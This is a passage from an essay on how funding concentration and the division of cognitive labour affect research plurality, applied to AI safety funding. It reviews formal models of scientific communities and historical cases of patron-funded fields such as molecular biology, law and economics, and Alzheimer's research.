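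Urgency can also favour concentration. In a second model, Kitcher let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that two theories are true, and p the chance that a true theory overcomes its current difficulties if enough people work on it. Having everybody work on the true theory is worth u₁, and having everybody work on the false one is worth −u₁. Splitting the community and eventually settling the dispute is worth a smaller amount, u₂. Splitting is better when p × u₂ is greater than (q₁ − q₂) × u₁. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and u₂ is half of u₁, splitting is better only if p exceeds 0.4. People who expect dangerous AI systems very soon may reasonably think that u₂ is small, because settling a dispute too late is worth little.

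The most damaging criticism is that the prize works only if everyone knows how many people are on each agenda and agrees on each agenda's chances. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) rebuilt the model as a simulation with 500 researchers choosing between an easy project and a hard one. They placed the researchers on a surface and let each see only the choices of people within a certain distance. When researchers could see everyone, at about 24 units, the simulation reproduced Strevens's results, and most researchers worked on the hard project, which needed more people. At 12 units or fewer, most worked on the easy project. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the hard one.

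A researcher who can see only a few colleagues on the easy project overestimates how much one more person would add to it. Disagreement about how hard the projects were had smaller effects than this limited vision. It misallocated between 1 and 7 per cent of researchers in one set of runs, and up to nearly 12 per cent when the projects differed more in difficulty. When Muldoon and Weisberg combined limited vision with disagreement, the two errors sometimes partly cancelled out, though not for a reason that someone designing an institution could rely on. They expect the priority rule to make the misallocation worse, because it pushes still more people towards a project that already has too many.

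They also doubt that a research project has an objective probability of success. Phlogiston chemistry was never going to explain combustion, however many people worked on it, so its chance of success was zero from the beginning. A figure such as 0.6 can only be a bet, and different people will make different bets. The arithmetic of the ten researchers still holds, but the 0.6 has to come from somebody's opinion. A large grant-maker sees many applications, so it can notice more easily than individual researchers that an agenda has too few people, but it also imposes its own bet on everybody it funds.

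### Slower communication and transient diversity

In Kitcher's model, researchers learn nothing until somebody solves the problem. Kevin Zollman (2007) studied what happens when they learn from one another as they work. He borrowed a model from economics in which each scientist repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. Scientists use whichever option they currently think is best, then update their beliefs by the rules of probability, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. If an unlucky run of results convinces all of them that the better option is worse, they stop using it and never discover the mistake.

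Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60 per cent. Five groups each try the new treatment on ten patients, and abandon it if fewer than half recover. If they pool their 50 results before deciding, there is about a 6 per cent chance that they will all abandon the better treatment. If each group decides on its own results, each has about a 17 per cent chance of abandoning it, but the chance that all five do is only about 1 in 8,000. Otherwise, at least one group continues and can later show the others that the new treatment is better. However, some groups spend longer on the worse treatment.

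In Zollman's simulations, communities whose members saw less of one another's results were more likely to reach the right answer in some conditions, but they took longer to reach it. In a later paper, Zollman (2009) used the history of stomach ulcers to illustrate the danger of early agreement. In the early twentieth century doctors disagreed over whether acid or bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a flawed study by Eddy Palmer persuaded most of them that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the bacterial theory revived only with the work of Robin Warren and Barry Marshall in the 1980s.

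Such a community needs transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. Limited communication can produce it. So can stubbornness, because a scientist who starts with very strong opinions will keep testing an option after the rest have given up. But the two work badly together. People who are both stubborn and isolated learn so slowly that the variety may never give way to agreement, and the community can look much like the Thomists and Scotists with their separate universities.

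Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that reducing communication helps a field only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data and options that are almost equally good. On easy problems nearly every community finds the right answer, and restricting communication only delays it. Good data are also scarcest on hard problems, so keeping data from people is especially wasteful there. The general finding that communities need a period of variety is much more robust, since it appears in many models that produce the variety in different ways.

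The model fits some parts of AI safety better than others. Two methods for making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests can be scored on the same scale, like the payouts of two slot machines, but there is no common score for comparing interpretability with the theory of idealised agents.

### Research as a landscape

Slot-machine models are also limited because everyone knows from the start which options exist. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models researchers who have to discover the options. Each place on a map is a research approach, and its height is the value of what somebody could find there. The researchers start without knowing where the hills are. Some climb while ignoring what others have done. "Followers" prefer places that others have already visited, and "mavericks" avoid them. Mavericks did much better than followers in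 the simulations, and adding a few mavericks to a community of followers improved its performance.

Thoma pointed out that if mavericks do better, the best community consists entirely of mavericks rather than a mixture of mavericks and followers, which leaves no division of labour to explain. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) went further, identifying errors behind the original conclusions and arguing that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best way to search.

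Thoma built a different model in which a mixture does help the community. Her "explorers" look for approaches unlike any that others have tried, and her "extractors" work near existing results. The explorers always find less of significance, so few people would choose to explore without some extra reward, and she suggests a bonus for novelty. This finding is more useful than the original one because it traces the problem to explorers losing out by doing work that helps the community. In AI safety, a young researcher who spends three years on an unfamiliar agenda may help everyone by showing that it leads nowhere, and then have very little to show an employer.

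Copying successful colleagues can also narrow a field too early. In *Better than Best*, the philosopher Jingyi Wu compared groups whose members always copy the best available solution with groups whose members copy a randomly chosen solution that is better than their own. The second kind of group can do better because its members spread over several decent solutions for a while, one of which may lead to something superior. The first kind may get stuck on a solution that any small change would make worse.

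### A central funder and a lottery

In all these models researchers choose their own projects. Avin (2017), in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, argued that this is only partly true of real science, where most proposals never get money, and added a central funder to the landscape. In the 50-year simulation, researchers work on grants of two to seven years. When a grant ends, its results are added to a running total and the researcher looks for a higher point nearby on the landscape. The funder then chooses between researchers whose grants have ended and newcomers placed at random points. About one applicant in five is funded.

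Avin compared several ways of choosing:

- **Perfect foresight** funds the projects with the highest true value, which no real funder can know. It serves as a benchmark.
- **Peer review** funds the most valuable projects among those close enough to past work for reviewers to judge, and rejects the rest.
- **A lottery** picks applicants at random.
- **Old boys** renews the original researchers for ever and admits nobody new.
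- **Triage** gives half the grants by peer review and half by lottery among projects that reviewers cannot judge.

The value of projects also changes over time. Repeating a completed project is worth nothing. In the fuller version of the model, a major discovery lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new hill elsewhere on the map.

On large landscapes (100 by 100 places or more), the lottery and triage both produced more valuable research than peer review. In the fuller version they did about as well as perfect foresight, because a project that was valuable when the funder chose it might have lost its value by the time the researcher finished. Peer review kept funding projects near past successes, where less and less remained to find. It improved as reviewers became able to judge less familiar projects. Reviewers could see two places away in the main runs, but triage still did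 slightly better than peer review when they could see four or five.

Whether AI safety counts as a large landscape is a matter of judgement. The model places only 50 researchers on a landscape of 10,000 possible projects, so size depends on the number of distinct projects per researcher. Avin thinks 10,000 may be too low for a broad medical topic such as the search for new cancer therapies. AI safety has many more than 50 researchers, but they disagree even about what the problem is, which should make the landscape very large.

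The lottery's success also depends partly on assumptions that favour it. In the model, all researchers are equally good, experience makes no difference, and nobody shares results before a grant ends. Newcomers start at random points on the landscape and are productive immediately. In reality, many of the unfamiliar proposals would come from people who did not know what they were doing, and peer review exists partly to keep them out. Avin averaged only five runs for each setting and warned against using a single idealised model to set policy directly. The result is still useful for thinking about concentration, because the model's only funder gets much more variety by changing how it chooses proposals. A field's Herfindahl index could therefore stay at 10,000 while its research became far more diverse. Some real funders have tried partial lotteries, though their reasons often include saving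 reviewers' time.

### How industry money can change a field without corrupting anyone

Companies that pay for research can change which methods a field uses even if every researcher is honest. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, used a model and a case from the history of medicine to show how this happens when researchers use different methods and the field rewards those who produce more. Doctors once gave heart patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent sudden death. Researchers who measured heartbeats got favourable results, but a large trial that counted deaths found that some of the drugs killed people. A manufacturer in this position can fund researchers who already believe in measuring heartbeats, so it doesn't need to bribe anyone.

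The effect compounds. Suppose half the researchers in a field use a method that makes a company's product look good and half use one that doesn't. The company funds the first group, whose members then each publish twice as much as those in the second, and new researchers join the groups in proportion to each group's total output. The favoured method's share rises from 50 per cent to 67 in the next generation, then to 80, 89 and 94. This shift doesn't require any researcher to change their mind or publish anything dishonest.

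Holman and Bruner found that adding independent funding can make the bias worse unless it comes with further restrictions. An independent funder that judges merit by output will give more to the researchers whose output the company has already raised. The company does not need to know in advance whose methods suit it, because it can fund several groups and renew the grants of those whose results it likes. A variety of methods helps the company by giving it more to choose from.

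This mechanism seriously complicates the hope that plurality alone protects a field. If AI companies hire and fund researchers whose agendas fit their products, those agendas can grow without any of the researchers becoming less sincere. A philanthropist who follows publication records would amplify the effect, while one who deliberately funds what the companies neglect would counteract it. But the mechanism works for any funder with consistent preferences, including a philanthropist, so the same selection could happen in the half of the field that takes no company money.

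### Which ways of preserving variety are practical

Modellers have found many factors that can preserve a variety of approaches. Besides poor communication and stubbornness, they include confirmation bias, distrust between groups, a dominant group's habit of ignoring a marginalised one, and companies that read everyone's research while keeping their own secret. Most of these would make poor policy. Training scientists to be more biased would be unwise, and a rule against talking to colleagues would be hard to enforce and would slow progress on easy problems. Too much of any of these factors can also leave a field permanently divided, which outsiders can exploit. Tobacco companies, for example, paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

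Intervening through funding is more promising. A gambler facing several slot machines does well by usually playing the one that looks best and occasionally trying the others, perhaps less often as evidence builds up. A research community can do the same by keeping a small number of groups on the less likely options. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2015) showed why this is unlikely to happen by itself. Exploration benefits everyone, but the scientist who explores gives up the option that looks best, so each would rather leave it to someone else. A funder can pay for exploration directly.

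Funders cannot freely move researchers between agendas, however. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) stresses how hard it is for researchers to change methods, and argues that the division of labour depends on institutions as well as on individual incentives. A laboratory with expensive equipment and ten years of experience in one technique will not take up another just because a grant is available. It is often cheaper to keep an existing group going through an unfashionable period than to recreate it later. This is a reason for funders to give longer grants to people on less popular agendas, and perhaps to compensate them for the career risk.

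Coordination also becomes difficult when funders disagree about which agendas are unlikely to succeed. If everyone agreed that agenda B had a 40 per cent chance, they could assign it 40 per cent of the researchers. In AI safety, however, funders disagree about which agendas are promising. They could select at random among plausible proposals, or each could follow its own judgement. In the second case, the field's portfolio would combine their separate choices without requiring them to agree.

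Two other measures look fairly safe. A field can recruit people from more varied backgrounds and make sure that others listen to them, which may bring in questions that nobody was asking. It can also press companies to publish more. In one of Wu's models, a group that reads published research but withholds its own reaches the right answer more often than everybody else. The others have less evidence, so they explore for longer, and the secretive group learns from their exploration. A company that trains frontier models and keeps its safety results private would be in the same position. Requiring publication after a delay would share the benefit, but it would somewhat weaken the company's motive for doing the research.

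### The unilateralist's curse

Having more independent funders gives any project more chances of being funded, including a bad one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. All the members want the common good, but each estimates the action's value with some error. The action goes ahead if even one member thinks it worthwhile, so the decision falls to whoever overestimates its value the most. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

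Suppose each funder has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly backing a particular harmful project, for instance one that would publish a way to remove a model's safeguards. If n funders judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23 per cent with five funders and 54 per cent with fifteen.

If each funder would reject a good project half the time, the project has an even chance with a single funder and a 97 per cent chance with five, since the chance that all five reject it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Most of the benefit of extra funders therefore comes from the first few, while the harm keeps growing. Going from five funders to fifteen adds 3 points to the good project's chances and 31 points to the harmful one's. If the two kinds of project are equally common, and a harmful one does as much damage as a good one does good, the best number of funders is four,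 and fifteen are scarcely better than one. If a harmful project does ten times as much damage, even a single funder is no better than none.

Most failed research projects do far less harm than that. They waste some money and perhaps a few years of somebody's career, so for them the 97 per cent matters far more than the 23 per cent. The curse is a serious problem when an action is hard to undo, such as publishing a dangerous technique or starting a public campaign that discredits the whole field. The dispute over creating more large AI safety funders should take this distinction into account, because the same number of funders can be too few for theoretical research and too many for risky public actions.

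Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone when others in the same position have decided against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, points out that even they concede that history does not clearly support the principle. Many valuable things began with one person acting against general opinion. Conformity can also remove the benefit of having several funders. If five funders act only when a majority agrees, the harmful project goes ahead about 0.1 per cent of the time, but the good one goes ahead only 50 per cent of the time, the same as with a single funder.

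A weaker rule does better in this example. If a project needs approval from any two of the five, the harmful one goes ahead 2 per cent of the time and the good one 81 per cent of the time. Both figures are better than a single funder's. Funders could apply such a rule only to projects with a serious risk of harm and leave other projects to each funder's own judgement.

All of these figures assume that funders judge projects independently, which is doubtful in a field where they read the same forum and consult the same advisers. The table compares full independence with a case in which all funders share one judgement on half of the projects and judge the other half independently.

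| Arrangement | Harmful project funded: independent | Harmful project funded: half shared | Good project funded: independent | Good project funded: half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Five funders, one approval needed | 23% | 14% | 97% | 73% |
| Fifteen funders, one approval needed | 54% | 29% | over 99% | 75% |
| Five funders, two approvals needed | 2% | 4% | 81% | 66% |

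Shared judgement weakens both the curse and the benefit of extra funders. If funders always agreed, any number of them would behave like one, backing the harmful project 5 per cent of the time and the good one half the time, even though the field would be much less concentrated by the Herfindahl index. A new AI safety funder that hires its staff from an existing grant-maker and asks the same people for references would probably be closer to that case than to full independence. It would still protect grantees if the existing funder ran out of money, but would be much less help to an agenda that the existing funder had misjudged.

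## Histories of fields shaped by a few patrons

Unlike a simulated funder, which follows one rule for choosing projects for as long as the program runs, real patrons have trustees to satisfy, and most eventually stop paying. Historians and journalists have followed several patrons through much of the time they funded a field. Private foundations backed early work in molecular biology, cybernetics, behavioural economics, and law and economics, while research on Alzheimer's disease depended mainly on the US government and drug companies. The cases differ in how many patrons there were, what they asked for, how many rival agendas were active ten to twenty years later, and what happened when the original money ended.

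### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

In 1933 the Rockefeller Foundation began a programme in experimental biology under Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed its natural sciences division. Weaver wanted to apply the tools of physics and chemistry to living things, and in 1938 he named this work "molecular biology". According to *Science Spawned by Foundations*, from CSPO, a science policy centre in Arizona, a few private foundations supported most American medical research in universities before the Second World War, and Rockefeller was the main one in basic biology. The historian Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), estimates that the foundation spent about $25 million on American molecular biology between 1932 and 1959.

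Kohler (1976) explains in *The Management of Science* that the Rockefeller boards had previously avoided choosing research projects. In the 1920s they gave universities large sums for buildings and endowments and left the science to them. One board granted $16 million to the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, and two institutions received 98 per cent of what it spent in the United States. Despite this concentration, the board's officers had little say over what researchers studied.

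Weaver picked the projects himself. His typical grant was about $6,700 a year for three years. It usually paid for physical scientists and biologists to try a new technique on a biological problem, such as using radioactive isotopes to study physiology. By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics. At the typical rate, they would have cost about $260,000 a year. This was far less than the earlier building programme, but the grants gave him much more influence over what scientists did.

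Some of the experts the foundation consulted in 1934 saw the danger. Simon Flexner, who ran the Rockefeller Institute for medical research, argued that scientists would take up favoured subjects because they wanted grants. He also questioned whether a mathematician should be directing biology. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee behind the policy, partly agreed, writing that if a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, plenty of institutions would develop a zeal for it, but he kept the programme. To save money during the Depression, the trustees then abolished the grants that universities could spend as they liked and kept those tied to a programme, which strengthened Weaver's position.

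Weaver used this power to bring in outsiders. Only a few of his grantees in biochemistry were biochemists in the usual sense, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were notably absent. A patron with one dominant grant-maker can therefore add variety to an established field, at least for a time, by funding people its leaders would have passed over.

Rival agendas survived through molecular biology's best years. Organicists, who held that the organisation of a living thing explains features that its separate parts cannot, kept a following. *The conquest of vitalism or the eclipse of organicism?* (2013) credits this largely to the social networks around a small discussion club that met in England in the 1930s. Molecular biologists also disagreed about what their subject was. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, contrasts Weaver's broad version, which included X-ray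 studies of the protein in wool, with the narrower one that developed around DNA in the 1950s. When a British working group asked for more money for molecular biology in 1968, members of the Biochemical Society were outraged, and the Society replied that the subject was part of biochemistry.

Historians dispute how much the Rockefeller Foundation did to create molecular biology. According to *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, published by Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, the foundation established the new science "almost singlehandedly". *A report on scientific branch creation* found that 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 went to people Rockefeller had funded about 19 years earlier. But a foundation that supported many of the best laboratories would have funded many prizewinners even if its choices had made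 no difference.

The historian Pnina Abir-Am attacked the strong claim in 1982, and four other historians wrote replies. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) summarises her as arguing that the foundation sped up the spread of physical techniques into biology but did not directly bring about the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. Some of Kohler's evidence supports her. He found nothing new in Weaver's idea, which reformers in genetics and embryology were already promoting. Weaver admitted in 1936 that a considerable part of the money had bought more research without changing its nature, although he thought that certain projects would never have happened otherwise. The foundation probably had more influence on when biology adopted these techniques, and who used them, than on whether it adopted them.

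The Rockefeller Foundation's withdrawal from molecular biology did little harm to the field. Rockefeller Archive Center presents the exit as Weaver's own plan, which moved the money to agriculture once government and industry had begun paying for molecular biology. CSPO says federal money had displaced the foundation against Weaver's wishes. Abir-Am (2010), in *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy*, describes a foundation that failed to adapt after the war and chose to withdraw. In all three accounts, scientists could seek funding elsewhere. The foundation also left some grantees with long-term support. *Chemical Biology* (1954), in Engineering and Science, reported that in early 1954 the foundation offered the California Institute of Technology $1.5 million for chemical biology if the institute could raise the same amount within three years.

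### The Macy conferences and cybernetics

Weaver also supported the physicist Nicolas Rashevsky, who built a mathematical biology group in Chicago. Walter Pitts, a young logician, attended its seminars, and in 1943 he and the neurologist Warren McCulloch published a mathematical model of nerve cells in Rashevsky's journal. In 1946 Pitts and McCulloch joined the meetings that turned cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, into a movement.

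The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity in New York, paid for ten meetings on cybernetics between 1946 and 1953. Steve Heims tells their story in *The Cybernetics Group* (1991). About twenty regular members attended, including the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, along with invited guests. The foundation also published the proceedings of the last five meetings, but members relied on universities, the armed forces and other foundations to fund their research. Frank Fremont-Smith, the Macy officer in charge, mainly wanted people from different disciplines to understand one another, and he ran similar series on other subjects.

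He got the conversation he wanted, and Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) gave the movement its name and became its founding book. But the book did not explain how an anthropologist could use feedback, and the members never settled on a common research programme. Wiener and von Neumann had both stopped coming by the last meeting. Macy then ended the series, and no other patron took over funding the group as a whole.

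Ten to twenty years later, cybernetic ideas survived in several fields under other names. Bateson took them into the study of families and schizophrenia. Engineers used them in control theory, and a smaller number of researchers worked on artificial neural networks. Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the Macy proceedings, ran a laboratory for biological computing at the University of Illinois with military funding, and it closed in the 1970s after that funding ended. John McCarthy organised the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched artificial intelligence as a field, with $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation. He later wrote that he chose the field's name partly to escape association with cybernetics and with Wiener.

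Cybernetics showed very little of the narrowing that a single patron might cause. It also had few posts of its own, so its members returned to departments of mathematics, psychiatry or anthropology, where colleagues judged them by that department's standards. Whitley's theory would predict so little narrowing, since cyberneticians did not depend on one another for salary or reputation.

### Two foundations and behavioural economics

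Behavioural economists study how people's decisions differ from those of the perfectly rational agent in standard economic theory. Eric Wanner, a psychologist, began funding the subject at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation in 1984 and continued at the Russell Sage Foundation, where he became president in 1986. The programme was small, and Heukelom (2012) concludes in *A Sense of Mission* that its money mattered less than the sense of mission it gave to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the economist Richard Thaler and their associates.

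In his autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, Kahneman recalled advising Wanner against spending much. He thought that nobody could force people to take an interest in another discipline, and that paying psychologists to lecture economists was pointless. He suggested supporting the few economists who already wanted to listen. Wanner's first grant let Thaler spend a year with Kahneman in Vancouver.

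The group faced fierce opposition. In an interview on the Russell Sage Foundation's website, Wanner remembered a 1986 conference at the University of Chicago at which finance economists were "out to kill them". That hostility makes this case very different from one in which a patron controls a whole field. The two foundations were almost the only dedicated patrons of behavioural economics, but sceptics edited the journals where their grantees had to publish and ran the departments where they had to find jobs. The grantees could survive only by producing results that these sceptics would accept.

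Russell Sage later paid for training as well. From 1994 it supported two-week summer schools where leading researchers taught doctoral students, at a time when most universities offered no courses in the subject. It also gave students small grants. A panel of about ten researchers, including Kahneman, Thaler and Tversky, helped run these activities, so researchers Wanner had chosen also helped choose the next generation.

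By the early 2000s, Kahneman and Tversky's approach still had at least three active rivals. Standard theory dominated economics departments. Vernon Smith, whose laboratory markets often behaved much as standard theory predicted, shared the 2002 Nobel prize with Kahneman. In Berlin, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the rules of thumb Kahneman and Tversky had treated as sources of error often work very well. An older behavioural economics, associated with Herbert Simon, had remained marginal. The Russell Sage Foundation funded behavioural economics for more than three decades. By the time it introduced a successor programme on behavioural science and decision making, many universities were hiring behavioural economists with their own money.

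### The Olin Foundation and law and economics

Scholars of law and economics use economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, for example by asking whether making a factory pay for its pollution would prevent more damage than it costs. The subject was a niche at Chicago and Yale in the 1950s and 1960s, but by the late 1980s it was an established part of American legal education. Gindis and Medema, in *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines*, attribute much of this change to Henry Manne, a law professor who started a summer school in 1971 to teach economics to other law professors. Manne was also a talented fundraiser. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014), he learned by trial and error how to get money from conservative and libertarian patrons such as the John M. Olin Foundation and the Liberty Fund.

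The Olin Foundation became by far the largest funder of law and economics. Jane Mayer's *Dark Money* (2016) reports that it gave the field more than $68 million in all and paid 83 per cent of the cost of law and economics programmes in American law schools between 1985 and 1989. That share implies a Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, of at least 6,889 out of 10,000. James Piereson, the foundation's director, told the political scientist Steven Teles for *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) that he had seen law and economics as a way into the law schools. He expected it to make people more conservative, and deans who would have refused money for conservative constitutional law were willing to accept money for law and economics.

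Law and economics succeeded as a field, but the Olin Foundation lost control of its direction. According to a summary of Teles's account on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, moderate liberals increasingly outnumbered the free marketeers whom Olin preferred as the field became mainstream, and the work became more mathematical and so less useful to people outside economics. By 1998 Thaler and two law professors, Christine Jolls and Cass Sunstein, were publishing a behavioural approach to the subject that questioned the assumption in its standard models that people act rationally.

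Olin could not easily prevent this, because its 83 per cent share was of the cost of special programmes, while the law schools appointed most of the professors and paid their salaries. A scholar who offended Olin risked losing a workshop or a summer stipend but would still have had a job. Funding for the programmes was therefore very concentrated, but the professors' dependence on it was low. Crooked Timber (2009) describes a second strategy that kept more control, in which Manne built up the law school at George Mason University as an explicitly libertarian institution. Olin's programmes at established universities gave the ideas more prestige but let those universities decide who would develop them.

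The conservative legal movement had well-funded rivals. The Ford Foundation had helped to build the liberal legal establishment, as Philanthropy Daily notes, and Levine, in *Steve Teles' The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, points out that liberal legal scholarship, advocacy and teaching had far more money than conservative intellectuals ever did. Conservative donors also supported agendas that contradicted one another, which Teles calls "spread-betting". They backed law and economics, religious conservatism and the view that judges should follow the original intent of the constitution.

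John Olin wanted his foundation to spend all its money while people who shared his views ran it, and it closed in 2005. Harvard and other law schools still have law and economics centres named after him.

### The amyloid hypothesis in Alzheimer's research

According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in a 1992 paper, Alzheimer's disease begins when fragments of a protein called amyloid-beta build up in the brain. No single patron played Weaver's role in this field. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American government funder of medical research, relied on panels of scientists to judge proposals, and drug companies spent heavily on their own trials. Neither the NIH nor the companies formally required anyone to work on amyloid.

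Critics still say that the amyloid agenda crowded out others. For a 2019 investigation in the medical news site STAT, Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists who had pursued other explanations. They said a group of amyloid supporters had influenced which papers the leading journals accepted, which applications the panels approved and who got tenure. Every field turns people down, and interviews with disappointed researchers cannot establish how good their rejected proposals were. But the complaint is consistent with Avin's simulation, in which peer reviewers kept funding projects close to past successes without being told to.

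Charles Piller reported in *Science* in 2022 that the NIH spent about $1.6 billion that year on projects mentioning amyloid, roughly half of its Alzheimer's budget. This figure overstates the amyloid agenda's share because it includes projects that mention amyloid while testing some other idea. Piller's article was mainly about a much-cited 2006 paper on one form of amyloid, which appeared to contain manipulated images. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024.

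Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis have always pointed to genetics, because the rare mutations known to cause Alzheimer's early in life affect how the body makes amyloid-beta. For years, drug trials gave them little support. Then *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck et al., 2023) reported on 1,795 patients, half of whom received an antibody that removes amyloid. After 18 months, the treated patients had declined 27 per cent less than the others, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Many doctors consider that too small for patients to notice. About one in eight treated patients had swelling in the brain. A second antibody, donanemab, also slowed decline in a large trial that year.

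These trials show that the agenda had some value. They don't show whether half the money was too much, because an agenda can be right and still have more people working on it than it can use, as in Kitcher's model.

Several rival theories survived into the 2000s and 2010s, including ones about inflammation, blood vessels, infection and tau, another protein that accumulates in patients' brains, but they were not always tested. In 1991, Ruth Itzhaki and colleagues reported finding herpes virus DNA in the brains of elderly people, but it was 2025 before a team at Columbia University announced the results of a substantial trial of an antiviral drug in Alzheimer's patients. The drug did not help. If that result holds up, it took more than thirty years to get evidence against the infection hypothesis, or at least this version of it, that a modest grant might have produced much earlier. Critics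 of a dominant agenda usually regret the cures it may have delayed, but it can also delay the negative results that would let researchers move on.

### The cases compared

| Field | Patrons | What they asked for | Rival agendas ten to twenty years later | When the patron left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | One dominant foundation, Rockefeller | Physical techniques applied to biology | Biochemistry, organicism, and a split between broad and narrow versions | Government and industry took over in the 1950s |
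| Cybernetics | One for the meetings, Macy; others for research | Conversation between disciplines | Artificial intelligence, neural networks, control theory, family therapy | Nobody took over the group, and members dispersed |
| Behavioural economics | Two foundations, Sloan and Russell Sage | Work that economists would take seriously | Standard theory, experimental markets, Gigerenzer's rules of thumb | Russell Sage stayed for over thirty years; universities were hiring by then |
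| Law and economics | One dominant foundation, Olin, and several smaller ones | A route for free-market ideas into law schools | Liberal legal scholarship, originalism, behavioural law and economics | Centres and professors remained after 2005 |
| Alzheimer's research | One main government funder, and drug companies | Proposals that panels of experts approved; drugs | Tau, inflammation, blood vessels, infection, some barely tested | The patrons have not left |

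The number of patrons in a field is a poor guide to how many rival research agendas survive. The Olin Foundation paid for more than four-fifths of law and economics programmes but could not keep the field on the course Olin preferred. Alzheimer's researchers had funding from competing companies and from a public agency with many independent reviewers, yet they have the most serious complaints about crowding out. The reviewers shared a view of which problems were important, and this mattered more than their number.

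A patron's influence also depended on how much of a researcher's livelihood it controlled. Behavioural economists could turn to economics departments, law professors to law schools and Weaver's grantees to universities, so most had a second source of support with its own standards. Many independent AI safety organisations pay salaries out of grants, so a philanthropist who withdrew would take away jobs as well as workshops. In that respect they are more exposed to Coefficient Giving than law professors were to Olin, even though Olin provided a larger share of its field's programme money.

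### People, meetings and posts

Foundations tend to choose people more than topics. Heukelom describes a common strategy among American foundations of picking an individual or a small group and supporting them until they succeed, and Wanner did this with Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler. The evidence on Weaver is mixed. Kohler's 1976 article shows him selecting projects by how well they fitted his programme. However, García Deister notes that several historians on opposite sides of the dispute about Rockefeller agree that it backed particular people, and quotes a later book in which Kohler says that Weaver mainly wanted to help individuals who worked across disciplines. Choosing projects and choosing people are compatible, since a grant-maker who wants a certain kind of project will look for people likely to propose it.

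Funding people rather than projects helps plurality, because researchers can follow the evidence away from the original plan without asking permission. But it also makes a field depend on whom the grant-maker happens to know. Once the researchers Russell Sage had chosen were helping to select and teach students, a newcomer who disagreed with the group would have found it harder to get in.

Meetings and training are cheap compared with research. Manne's summer school taught law professors enough economics to use in their own work, and the Macy meetings needed little more than a hotel and a stenographer. The two patrons paid for similar things but got very different results. Manne's pupils returned to law schools where a growing number of colleagues also used economics, and where Olin soon funded permanent programmes. Members of the Macy meetings had no similar institutions to go to.

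In 1938 Weaver called biophysics "an orphan subject" because able young physicists hesitated to enter a profession with so little chance of a permanent job. Building it up would have required professorships, laboratories and systematic training, which the foundation was unwilling to pay for. He concentrated instead on biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology, which already had departments. Grant-makers who want quick results will usually find it sensible to support agendas that others already employ people to pursue, and this leaves agendas without such jobs further behind.

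Funding posts directly may work less well than the successful cases suggest. Olin and the Federalist Society, an association of conservative lawyers, paid for one- or two-year positions for conservatives and moderates who wanted to become law professors. Cady (2010) quotes Teles as saying that it was too early to tell whether the scheme had been effective, and that its effect was very hard to separate from that of a changing legal culture.

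### The fields that nobody wrote up

In every case here, historians cannot test whether the field would have grown without its patron. Behavioural economics might have grown without Wanner, since Kahneman and Tversky had already published their most famous papers by 1979. Law and economics rose in the same years as Ronald Reagan's conservative politics, which makes Olin's effect hard to isolate. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have?*, a review of Teles's book, ranks law and economics as the least important of the three parts of the conservative legal movement.

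The sources are also biased towards the patrons. Kohler and Teles worked extensively from foundation records, which contain far more about what officers intended than about what researchers would have done without the funding. Foundations have written some of the most flattering accounts themselves. The Russell Sage Foundation, for example, calls its own programme "instrumental" in the development of behavioural economics.

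The largest gap in these histories is in their choice of cases. Historians write about molecular biology because it succeeded and about cybernetics because its members were brilliant. They seldom study an agenda that three people proposed without foundation support and abandoned within five years, and such an agenda has no archive. Without these cases, nobody can say how often good agendas fail for lack of a patron, or how often patrons back agendas that fail. A fairer study would begin with everyone who applied to a foundation in a given year and follow both those it funded and those it rejected.

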